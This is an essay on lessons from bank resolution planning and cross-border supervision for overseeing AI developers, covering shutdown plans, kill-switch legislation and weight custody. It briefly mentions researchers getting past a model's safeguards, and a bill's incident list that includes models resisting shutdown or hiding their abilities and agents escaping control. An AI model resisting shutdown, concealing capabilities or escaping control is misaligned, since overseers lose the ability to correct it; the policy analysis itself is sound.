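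| Funding needs | How much cash and capital each subsidiary would need after the parent fails |
| Who takes over | Which businesses would carry on under a new parent, which would go to a buyer and which would close |

Lehman Brothers is the usual example of why these details matter. Its London business sent its spare cash to the New York parent every night, so when the parent went bankrupt in September 2008, the London business had almost no cash to operate with.

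The largest US banks now plan for a "single point of entry", in which only the parent company fails. Its shareholders and bondholders bear the losses, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and process payments stay open. This works only if the parent files for bankruptcy while it can still afford to support the subsidiaries.

Suppose a group has $45 billion in cash and easily sold assets, and its subsidiaries would need $30 billion to survive the parent's bankruptcy. If the group is losing $3 billion a day, it will fall to $30 billion in five days. If the lawyers need two days to prepare the filing, the board must decide by the time the group is down to $36 billion. If the group were losing $10 billion a day, it would have only a day and a half, less time than the lawyers need.

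### How the agencies judge the plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the holding companies' plans together. A shortcoming is a weakness that the bank should fix in its next plan. A deficiency is more serious, and if both agencies find one, they can declare the plan not credible and require a new one. A bank that does not fix its plan can face higher capital or liquidity requirements or limits on its growth. Zhang (2026) explains in *Too Scared to Use* that after two more years without a fix, the agencies can make the bank sell parts of its business.

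In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Four of the five fixed the problems by the October deadline. Wells Fargo did not, partly because it had not shown how it would simplify its legal entities, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank submitted a better plan.

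In June 2024, the agencies found shortcomings in four of the eight banks' plans: those of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. All four shortcomings concerned how the bank would wind down its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, which is a stricter finding, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so it was treated as a shortcoming.

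The agencies found no shortcomings in the next set of plans from the eight banks or in those from 56 foreign banks, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The four banks had known exactly what to fix, so real improvement is plausible. But the agencies were also loosening supervision generally at the time, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the change came from more lenient review.

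The FDIC has a separate resolution planning rule for insured banks, rather than their parent companies, and it is cutting that rule back. In April 2025 it waived parts of the plans that it considered speculative or of little value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). A June 2026 proposal would go much further by raising the rule's threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, stopping the FDIC from judging whether a submission is credible, and ending its expectation that banks test their capabilities (Cleary Gottlieb, *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*).

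Dropping the speculative parts makes sense. When a bank fails, the FDIC chooses between a quick sale, a liquidation and a temporary "bridge" bank according to the circumstances, so the bank's own guess about how it would be resolved matters less than accurate information about its systems, staff and contracts. KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* notes that banks would still have to supply this operational information. Because the FDIC would rely on it, the bank's ability to produce it should be tested. If a bank has never tried to assemble its records for a buyer over a weekend, neither the bank nor the FDIC knows whether it can.

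### The plans in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022, three months before it failed. The bank described several ways the FDIC could resolve it, including a sale of the whole bank, and expected any of them to be orderly. Officials instead resorted to the emergency deposit guarantee and loans to other banks.

The FDIC took over the bank, ran it through a bridge bank and sold much of it to First Citizens, broadly as set out in the bank's plan, so Zhang's conclusion that regulators abandoned the plan is slightly too harsh. The plan's main gap was that it covered the bank's failure only as an isolated event. By the weekend depositors were running on other banks too, and nothing in one bank's plan could calm them.

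Credit Suisse was a fairer test, since it had largely caused its own troubles and the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had described its emergency plans in 2022 as effective and ready to use. The authorities had also prepared a single-point-of-entry resolution. In March 2023 they instead arranged for Credit Suisse's rival UBS to buy it, using emergency law to deny shareholders a vote. To persuade UBS, the Swiss National Bank offered loans of up to about $108 billion and the government promised to cover up to about $10 billion of losses. FINMA also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, even though shareholders, who would normally lose their money first, received something from UBS.

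UBS gave up the government's guarantee five months later without having used it, so the rescue cost taxpayers less than many had feared. The rescue also left Switzerland with a bank whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the country's economy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later found that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution instead.

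Zhang's explanation is that officials in a panic will almost never try an untested tool when bailouts have worked before. Wealthy investors are demanding a rescue, a mistake could cause a recession, and officials cannot yet tell whether the trouble is confined to one bank. He suggests extending the full resolution rules to somewhat smaller banks, so officials can practise on failures that matter less.

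The Credit Suisse case supports his account of how officials behave, but it does not show whether the plan would have worked. The Swiss also had a willing buyer that weekend, and a sale would appeal to any official, even one with a well-tested plan.

Large banks each spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on their early plans, at a cost of up to $105 million, according to GAO figures cited by Zhang. Supervisors learned from the plans which subsidiary held which assets and which services the others relied on. Banks moved shared services into units that could survive the parent's bankruptcy, and changed derivatives contracts so that trading partners could not all cancel them at once.

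Zhang doubts that the planning exercise improves how banks are run, since they file plans repeatedly and soon get used to it. Wells Fargo is evidence against this view, because it revised its approach to its legal entities after the agencies restricted its growth. But capital rules also penalized size and complexity in those years, so planning alone does not explain why banks became simpler.

### Three problems called shutdown

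People who call for AI shutdown plans may mean plans for any of three problems. A developer may have to withdraw a dangerous model while staying in business, which resembles recovery. It may go bankrupt while hospitals and companies still depend on a safe model, which resembles resolution. The third problem, which arises in both cases, is protecting the model weights and users' data. A good answer to one problem can make another worse. For example, a dangerous model must be cut off quickly, but cutting off a safe model just as quickly because its owner has run out of money would cause needless harm.

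### Withdrawing a model: Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

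Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no details of the danger. The statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

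Amazon researchers had raised the concern after getting past Fable 5's safeguards and using it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

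The episode showed that a developer can switch off a public model within hours, but the shutdown was crude. An order about foreign nationals cut off every American user as well, and it may have kept some of the engineers best placed to fix the problem away from the model. If Anthropic had already verified certain groups of customers, it could have kept serving them.

No one had also settled how the ban would end. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls the government's approach ad hoc and says the ban ended through informal negotiations. A plan listing the tests a model must pass before it returns would have given both sides a goal.

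The withdrawal was also an easy test for customers because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few of them can have rebuilt their work around it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much harder.

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make some of this law. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

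After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the model weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day if it did not. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The bill has two significant gaps. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, described a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Some of the listed incidents are early signs, such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding what it can do. The list does not include the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards, so the bill would probably not have authorized the Fable 5 order. The second gap is that the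 bill applies to technology a company offers to others, which appears to exclude a model used only inside the company.

### Going bankrupt: Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, partners and fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The court approved a timetable with an auction on 1 December, as the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set out. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

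The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption. It also named a backup bidder in case the sale falls through. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

This is a good result for users who want to keep talking to their chatbots. But the company had 50 days between filing and auction, while a failed bank has a weekend. Its service was also small enough for an investment firm to take over. A frontier developer would need cash to pay its enormous computing bills while a court looked for a buyer. If a reduced service cost $20 million a day, a 50-day search would cost $1 billion. This is the equivalent of a bank's funding needs in resolution, and a supervisor could require a developer to keep that much in a trust that its other creditors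 cannot claim.

No US agency can take over a failed AI developer and keep it running the way the FDIC can with a failed bank. The policy group New Consensus wants to extend crisis resolution to major AI providers and turn those that fail into public utilities, with the conversion funded by levies on the industry. That would protect customers, but the government would need people who could operate the models safely from the first day. A smaller step would be to let a court appoint an administrator the supervisor has already approved.

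Contracts can also complicate a sale. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that some non-exclusive licences are hard to transfer in bankruptcy, because laws outside bankruptcy can let the licensor refuse to deal with a new company. A buyer might therefore acquire a model without the right to use software or data the service depends on. Developers could address this by getting their suppliers' consent to a transfer in advance.

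### Keeping weights and data safe

Character.AI put its models, training data and users' private conversations up for sale in the same proceedings. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company first tried to hide who was behind the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs, and named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid.

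Under the final terms of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A model may still retain traces of the conversations it was trained on. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether it had a right to the data. A pause would have used up the company's remaining cash, so these questions are better answered before a company fails.

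Who buys a bankrupt developer's frontier model could affect national security. The US government can already block many foreign purchases, but an American buyer with poor computer security might be almost as dangerous. Bankruptcy courts usually aim to get creditors the best price, so the law would need to let a supervisor reject an unsafe buyer before the auction.

A bankrupt company may also lose its security staff while it still holds the weights. One protection would be to encrypt the stored copies and divide the key among the developer, an independent trustee and the supervisor, so that any two of them could unlock the copies. The trustee and the supervisor could then recover a model even if everyone at the company had left. The same arrangement would suit a model withdrawn as dangerous, since investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong but nobody should be able to restart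 the model alone. It would not protect copies in active use or weights the developer has already published.

### What an AI developer's plan might contain

| Part of the plan | What the developer would set out | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent customers | Who uses the model for work that cannot stop, and how long each could manage without it | Ask a sample of them to work without it for an hour |
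| Fallback models | The older or rival model each customer would switch to, and whether it has enough computing power | Switch a small share of real requests at a quiet time |
| Custody of weights | Where every copy is, and who holds the keys | Search for unlisted copies; have the key-holders unlock a test file |
| Decision rights | Who can withdraw a model in the middle of the night, and who can approve its return | Call the person on duty without warning |
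| Internal use | How to stop every AI agent working inside the company | Stop them all and time it |
| Money | The cash needed to run a reduced service until a sale or closure | Run the reduced service for a day and compare the cost with the estimate |

The fallback needs particular care because an earlier version may share the fault that led to the withdrawal, and a rival may not have the computing power to take on millions of new users in a day. Anthropic already uses a fallback on a small scale. When the filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Because this happens in ordinary use, engineers find out quickly if the fallback breaks.

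Most of the plan would never get that kind of daily test. Suppose that withdrawing a model safely takes ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working, and that failures are independent. The whole plan then has only about a 60 per cent chance of working. If rehearsals raise each step to 99 per cent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Without rehearsals, nobody would know which figure was closer to the truth, because the people who write a plan cannot list the problems they have not thought of. Silicon Valley Bank's managers ran into such problems with their untested arrangements for borrowing from the Federal Reserve.

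Rehearsals also make officials more willing to use a plan. If Zhang is right that regulators avoid untested tools in a crisis, a supervisor who has never seen a developer move its customers to a fallback will hesitate to order a withdrawal, for fear of cutting off a hospital. Several successful rehearsals would let the supervisor act sooner.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require developers to have a shutdown capability, but not to practise using it. A supervisor could ask for a small drill every three months and a larger one before each major release, with examiners choosing the time. Drills can cause outages, so they should start with a small share of users and exclude emergency services until the fallback has proved reliable.

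## Supervising firms that operate across borders

Winding down a failed bank is harder when it operates in many countries, because each country has its own supervisor and its own depositors to protect. The supervisor in the country where a bank is based is called its home supervisor, and those in the other countries where it operates are its host supervisors. They divide the work of supervising it under principles that the Basel Committee first issued in 1975 and has revised since, usually after a bank failure exposed a gap.

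### Herstatt and the first rules

Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in West Germany. It lost heavily on currency trading. The German authorities had early and repeated warnings but did little until 26 June 1974, when they withdrew its licence. German banks had closed for the day, but New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and never received the dollars it owed them.

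Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, reports that New York banks then held back payments until they had received the money to cover them, and that on two or three days payment clearing ran until 1 a.m. From 1 July they could recall an international payment until the following morning. London banks then refused payments from the Continent that came with similar conditions. Schroders, a London merchant bank, told the Bank of England that it now needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken five minutes.

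Central bank governors from the leading industrial countries founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for banks' foreign offices between home and host supervisors. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee wanted to ensure that no bank escaped supervision and that supervision was adequate. The Concordat did not solve the problem of payments that cross time zones. Banks eventually addressed it with a system that settles both sides of a currency trade at the same time.

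### Branches and subsidiaries

A branch is legally part of the parent bank, so it fails when the parent fails. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital and can sometimes survive its parent's failure. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), a revised Concordat, uses this difference to divide supervision between the home and host countries' authorities.

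| Type of foreign office | Who checks that it has enough capital | Who checks that it can meet withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly the home supervisor | Mainly the host |
| Subsidiary | Home and host together | Mainly the host |
| Joint venture | Normally the country where the owners registered it | The country where the owners registered it |

The home supervisor also has to oversee the group as a whole, a practice called consolidated supervision. Without it, a group can count the same capital twice. If a parent bank invests €1 billion of its capital in a subsidiary, each company can report €1 billion of capital, but the group has only €1 billion to absorb losses.

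Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, links the 1983 revision of the Basel Concordat to the collapse of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano the year before. Ambrosiano had done much of its foreign business through a Luxembourg holding company that Luxembourg did not supervise as a bank. Under the revision, home supervisors were to make sure that somebody supervised such companies, or forbid the bank to own them. If a host country's supervisor thinks the home supervisor is inadequate, it can discourage the bank from operating there, impose conditions or, where its law allows, keep the bank out.

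### BCCI and the missing supervisor

The founders of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) structured it so that no supervisor was responsible for the whole group. They registered the holding company and one main bank in Luxembourg and the other main bank in the Cayman Islands, ran the business from London, and divided the audit between two firms. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains how each authority could leave the bank to another. Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole because BCCI did little business there, the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank. BCCI had 365 offices around the world, according to the sum of figures given in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1992).

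Some host regulators saw the danger. In the 1970s New York's chief bank regulator, John Heimann, blocked a BCCI-backed attempt to buy a local bank because he could not establish BCCI's true condition. BCCI later bought American banks through front men.

In 1988 supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college, a standing group to coordinate their oversight of BCCI, and others soon joined. The full fraud began to emerge in those years, after a single auditor took over the whole group. But the supervisors still kept secrets from one another. In spring 1990 the auditor told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank tried to keep BCCI open and withheld information that the Federal Reserve had asked for. According to the Senate report, this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Bank also let BCCI move its headquarters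 and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators could not reach them. The authorities closed BCCI on 5 July 1991.

A British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham was less critical of the Bank of England. According to the government's summary in Hansard, he found no bad faith or cover-up but thought the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long. He thought the most important lesson was that governments should outlaw group structures that hide a bank's business from its supervisors.

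The Basel Committee turned several of its principles into minimum standards in 1992. Under these standards, every international bank should have a home supervisor that can oversee the whole group and collect information from its foreign offices. Both the home and host supervisors should approve a new foreign office, and a host can restrict or ban a bank whose home supervisor does not meet the standards. This would have given any host clear grounds to reject BCCI, but it would not have made the Bank of England share what it knew.

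### Iceland and the home state that could not pay

By 2008 Iceland's three largest banks had assets worth roughly ten times the country's yearly output. One of them, Landsbanki, took savings deposits online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Icesave operated through branches, so under European rules Iceland had the main responsibility for Landsbanki's soundness and for insuring the first €20,887 of each saver's deposits.

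Landsbanki failed on 7 October 2008, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund had far too little money to repay savers. The British and Dutch governments paid the savers in their own countries and tried to recover the cost from Iceland. Britain also froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. Icelandic voters twice rejected terms for repayment, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Icelandic state did not have to cover the fund's shortfall. The sale of Landsbanki's assets covered the deposits, but it took more than seven years.

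Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, took British savings through a subsidiary. The subsidiary also failed, but British officials had authority over it and quickly transferred its online savings accounts to the Dutch bank ING. Even if the Icelandic supervisor had been honest and diligent, Britain would still have faced the bill for Icesave, because Iceland was too small to back its banks. A host country therefore needs to consider whether the home government can pay as well as supervise.

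European officials are still closing gaps in the oversight of EU branches of banks from outside the bloc. The European Banking Authority promotes common practice among the EU's bank supervisors. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on cooperation and colleges of supervisors* (2026) would govern colleges for these branches, including how supervisors share information in an emergency.

### One college through a year

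Most large international banks now have a supervisory college. Supervisors formalized many of these groups shortly before the 2008 crisis, and more followed. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) warns that members tend to share less as a college grows. A bank may therefore have a core college, in which a few supervisors exchange detailed findings, and a universal college, in which a wider group receives more general information. Members usually sign agreements, often in pairs, on what they will exchange and how they will keep it secret.

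Supervisory colleges generally cannot make decisions, but those in the EU can jointly set a bank's capital requirements. Suppose a Swedish bank has subsidiaries in Denmark and Poland and a large branch in London. The Swedish supervisor leads the college, the Danish and Polish supervisors are members, and the British supervisor can only observe. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* admits observers from outside the EU only if their secrecy rules are at least as strict as the EU's.

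The steps below come mainly from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 710/2014* (2014), with invented dates and figures.

1. **January to March.** The college reviews the group's recovery plan.
2. **April and May.** The Danish and Polish supervisors send in their reviews of the local subsidiaries. The Swedish supervisor writes a draft report on the whole group and attaches their reviews, so readers can see if it has left out an awkward finding.
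3. **June.** The college meets, questions the bank's managers and compares proposals for extra capital under Pillar 2. The Polish supervisor wants 3 per cent for its subsidiary, but the Swedish one thinks 2 per cent is enough.
4. **July.** The Swedish supervisor sends out the final report. The members now have four months to agree.
5. **November.** If they agree, the decision binds them all. If they do not, any of them can ask the EBA to settle the matter before the four months run out. If nobody asks, the Swedish supervisor sets the requirement for the group and the Polish one sets it for the Polish subsidiary.
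6. **December.** The members plan the next year's examinations and decide which to do together.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790 adds some year-round duties. Members exchange an agreed set of warning indicators at least once a year, keep a list of out-of-hours telephone numbers, and alert one another quickly in an emergency.

EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) reports on six supervisory colleges that EBA staff followed closely in 2025, attending nine of their meetings. The staff judged cooperation to be good overall, but the home supervisor sometimes asked most of the hard questions. Some papers arrived only shortly before the meeting, which makes it hard for host supervisors to challenge a long report. Members still tended to discuss one subsidiary at a time instead of the risks to the whole group, and some colleges agreed capital requirements mainly in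 writing, with little discussion of the figures.

The Polish supervisor in the example can also get its 3 per cent by waiting, unless someone takes the dispute to the EBA. This protects Polish depositors but gives the supervisor less reason to compromise.

### Hosts that want their own capital

After 2008, several host countries decided that cooperation was not enough. The Vienna Initiative (2012), a forum set up when officials feared that western banks would pull out of central and eastern Europe, reported gaps between law and practice in cross-border supervision. It described these gaps mostly from the host countries' point of view.

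The United States went further with a 2014 Federal Reserve rule, which requires a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries to place them under a US holding company that meets American capital and liquidity requirements. The Federal Reserve had lent heavily to foreign banks during the crisis, and a parent's promise to support its subsidiary is least reliable when the parent is in trouble. The EU later required large foreign banking groups to set up similar holding companies there.

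Capital locked up in one country cannot cover losses in another. Suppose a group keeps €10 billion of capital in each of three countries and loses €12 billion in one of them. If supervisors in the other two countries refuse to let money leave, the subsidiary fails because it is €2 billion short, even though the group has €20 billion elsewhere. Each country's supervisor knows this can happen, so each has a reason to lock up capital before the others do.

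The euro area has gone furthest toward joint supervision, with teams that combine ECB staff with staff from the home and host authorities. Each team's coordinator works for the ECB and is usually from a different country than the bank. The team follows a single plan, and the ECB can make decisions even if a national authority objects.

Joint supervision solves most of the information problem, because a host country's examiners see the same files as everyone else. But host governments in the euro area resist letting banks move capital and cash freely out of local subsidiaries. Deposit insurance remains national, so a host country could have to pay if a subsidiary failed, even if it trusted the examiners.

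### Credit Suisse across borders

The largest international banks also have a crisis management group, which brings supervisors together with central banks and the authorities that would wind the bank down. The core members of Credit Suisse's group were Swiss, American and British authorities. They had worked on the bank's resolution plan for years, and in March 2023 they kept in close contact and prepared to support a Swiss resolution if one became necessary.

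The Financial Stability Board's review later that year found this preparation useful. It also found that authorities outside the core group needed better communication with the Swiss, and that cross-border legal questions remained about turning the bank's bonds into shares, especially under American securities law. The Swiss chose the sale to UBS, and the host authorities had no vote. The day after the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, wiped out some of Credit Suisse's bonds but not its shares, EU and British authorities tried to stop investors from selling similar bonds issued by other banks by publicly saying that under their own rules shareholders would take losses first.

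Supervisors also had earlier chances to act. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed. British, American and Swiss supervisors coordinated their investigations, but they announced the outcome only in July 2023, after UBS had taken over the bank. The college's discussions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a host pressed FINMA to move sooner. The public record suggests that the supervisors exchanged information well enough but could not make the home supervisor act faster.

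### What foreign governments can require of AI developers

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese and sell worldwide, so almost every other government is a host. The American companies do not yet have a federal home supervisor on which these hosts can rely. The logic of the Concordat would entitle host governments to set their own conditions or keep the models out.

The European Union has the strongest host powers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able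 to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that also covers risk assessment during development. The AI Office has little power over a model that a company trains in California and uses only for its own research.

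The UK's AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. In December 2024, when the British government was preparing a frontier AI bill, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested a division of labour much like the one in banking. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep emergency powers over companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. The plan is sensible, but it needs a foreign regulator that can give such assurances. Without one, Britain would repeat the Bank of England's mistake of leaving the supervision of BCCI to Luxembourg.

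Government AI institutes also work together in an international network that started in 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China, and it has no authority over developers. Members have run joint tests on publicly available models, in several languages and with AI agents, and found that small differences in how they set up a test can change the result. This is useful groundwork, because supervisors who get different scores for the same model will argue about the test.

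### Proposals for an international body

In 2023 Robert Trager and other researchers proposed an international organization that would certify how well countries regulate AI. Members would have to refuse imports that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. The Basel standards of 1992 similarly let host countries turn away banks from badly supervised countries, but did not require them to. Also in 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to coordinate national authorities' responses to AI risks.

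Both proposals are mainly about relations between governments. A college for each developer would add a place for supervisors to share findings about that company, and it could start with three or four supervisors and no treaty. Waiting for a full set of standards could take years. The Basel Committee first met in February 1975 and did not complete its first capital accord until July 1988. A group of AI supervisors could begin with a common form for reporting incidents and a shared method for testing AI agents.

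### Secret weights and missing trust

Host supervisors would also want to test a developer's models, but the home government is unlikely to let a copy of the weights leave the country. Hosts could instead send their tests to the home supervisor, whose examiners would run them on the developer's premises while a few host officials watched. The college would then share the results, but only a small core group would see any details that could help an attacker.

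Even a supervisory college depends on the home government's goodwill. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 barred all foreign nationals from using the model, which on its face would have included foreign examiners. A college agreement should therefore guarantee host supervisors access to safety findings even when the home government restricts access to the model.

A host country that bans a foreign bank from taking local deposits protects most of its savers from that bank. Banning the sale of an AI model protects a country much less, because criminals abroad could still use the model against its citizens, and AI agents that escaped a developer's control could attack computers anywhere.

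Requiring a local subsidiary would help only a little. It would give the host a company to fine and staff to contact at any hour, but the model might still run in a data centre abroad. The host could insist that the developer serve local customers from a data centre in the country, where officials could inspect records and cut off the service. But the developer would have to store another copy of the weights there, which would increase the risk of theft.

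Host countries could use access to their markets to influence what developers do before release. Suppose the EU provides 20 per cent of a developer's revenue, and Britain and Japan provide 5 per cent each. If Britain alone required evidence that an independent examiner had checked the company's internal use of AI, the developer might delay its British release. If all three required it, the developer would risk 30 per cent of its revenue by refusing. The United States might retaliate, so the hosts would do better to accept an American supervisor's examination if it met their standard.

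A supervisory college that included both the United States and China is much less likely. Each sees the other's AI developers as a security threat, and neither would share its supervisory files with the other. The Basel Committee began with countries that were already close partners, and China did not join until 2009. If American and Chinese developers have groups of supervisors at all, those groups will probably be separate for some time.

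Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets any host supervisor test those models without permission. The supervisor still can't see how a developer uses its unreleased models, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The two governments could still copy the emergency contact list that EU supervisory colleges keep. If AI agents from a developer in one country attacked computers in the other, officials would need to find out within hours whether the attack was deliberate and whether the developer had stopped the agents. They could agree in advance whom to call and what facts to exchange, such as when the attack began and which systems it had reached, without showing each other any model or examination report.

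## Differences between banks and AI developers, and the rival models

Bank supervisors developed their methods for firms that take deposits, and AI developers differ from those firms in ways that could make the methods fail. Some critics accept the need for oversight but would model it on how governments deal with stockbrokers, aircraft or dangerous products.

### What banks get in return

A bank that submits to supervision receives a charter, deposit insurance and the right to borrow from the central bank. Koonin argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that bank supervisors get their power from banks' dependence on these benefits. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models. An American supervisor would also have no authority over the many developers in other countries.

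The history of banking weakens this objection. Federal examiners started work in the 1860s, about fifty years before the Federal Reserve and seventy before federal deposit insurance. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another, also examined its members when rumours spread, and could suspend or expel them. These banks got something in return, such as the right to issue national banknotes or use the clearing house. But a government can create dependence by making it expensive to stay outside the system. When few state banks applied for national charters, Congress put a 10 per cent tax on state banknotes, and hundreds of banks converted.

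Wills's scheme would do this by banning large training runs at any developer that refused supervision. The ban would have to cover sales too, or a developer could train abroad and sell to Americans. For example, a developer that earned $28 billion a year in the United States, and that expected supervisors to delay one release a year at a cost of $3 billion, would lose far more by leaving than by accepting supervision.

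Congress could also offer developers relief from state laws in exchange for federal oversight. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. The three main bills now before Congress do not offer this exchange, because they would leave stronger state laws in place.

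The objection therefore depends on whether a developer would lose more by leaving than by staying. The largest American companies probably would, but a supervisor would still have little power over foreign developers or models whose weights are already public. Koonin himself sees merit in examiners who learn about problems in confidence and can require fixes. His main warning is that domestic supervision cannot restrain AI development worldwide.

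### No agreed unit of risk

A bank reports its loans, losses and capital in money, so a supervisor can add them up and compare one bank with another. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) gives the example of a bank's scorecard for borrowers, a short list of factors with fixed weights. A supervisor could read it and ask why the bank chose each factor. AI models, by contrast, change continuously, and their behaviour varies by chance.

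Tests of AI models mostly measure what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that they rarely establish how its abilities translate into risk. A model might solve 80 per cent of a set of hacking problems, but nobody can convert that score into the probability of a damaging attack.

Supporters of dedicated continuous supervision argue that officials should rely on judgement when they cannot measure what they supervise, because a detailed rule needs something to measure. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and they accept that more rules might be preferable if this is wrong.

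The contrast with banks is also smaller than it looks, because nobody can measure a bank's probability of failure either, and banks' own models tend to understate their risks. But a bank can dispute an examiner's arithmetic much more easily than a developer could dispute an opinion that its training methods are unsafe.

Having two teams score the same developer independently would show whether examiners' judgement is reliable enough. If the teams usually disagreed, the supervisor should rely more on facts that anyone can check, such as how many security alerts went unread.

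Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review defined in advance. If building takes six months and checking takes nine, unanswered questions about one model will pile up while the company trains the next. They warn that neither number measures safety, since a long review can still be done badly.

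### Losses that money cannot cover

When a bank's loans go bad, its capital absorbs the first losses, deposit insurance protects most customers, and the central bank can lend to other banks before panic spreads. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that nobody could mount a similar rescue if an AI system with the wrong goals spread out of control.

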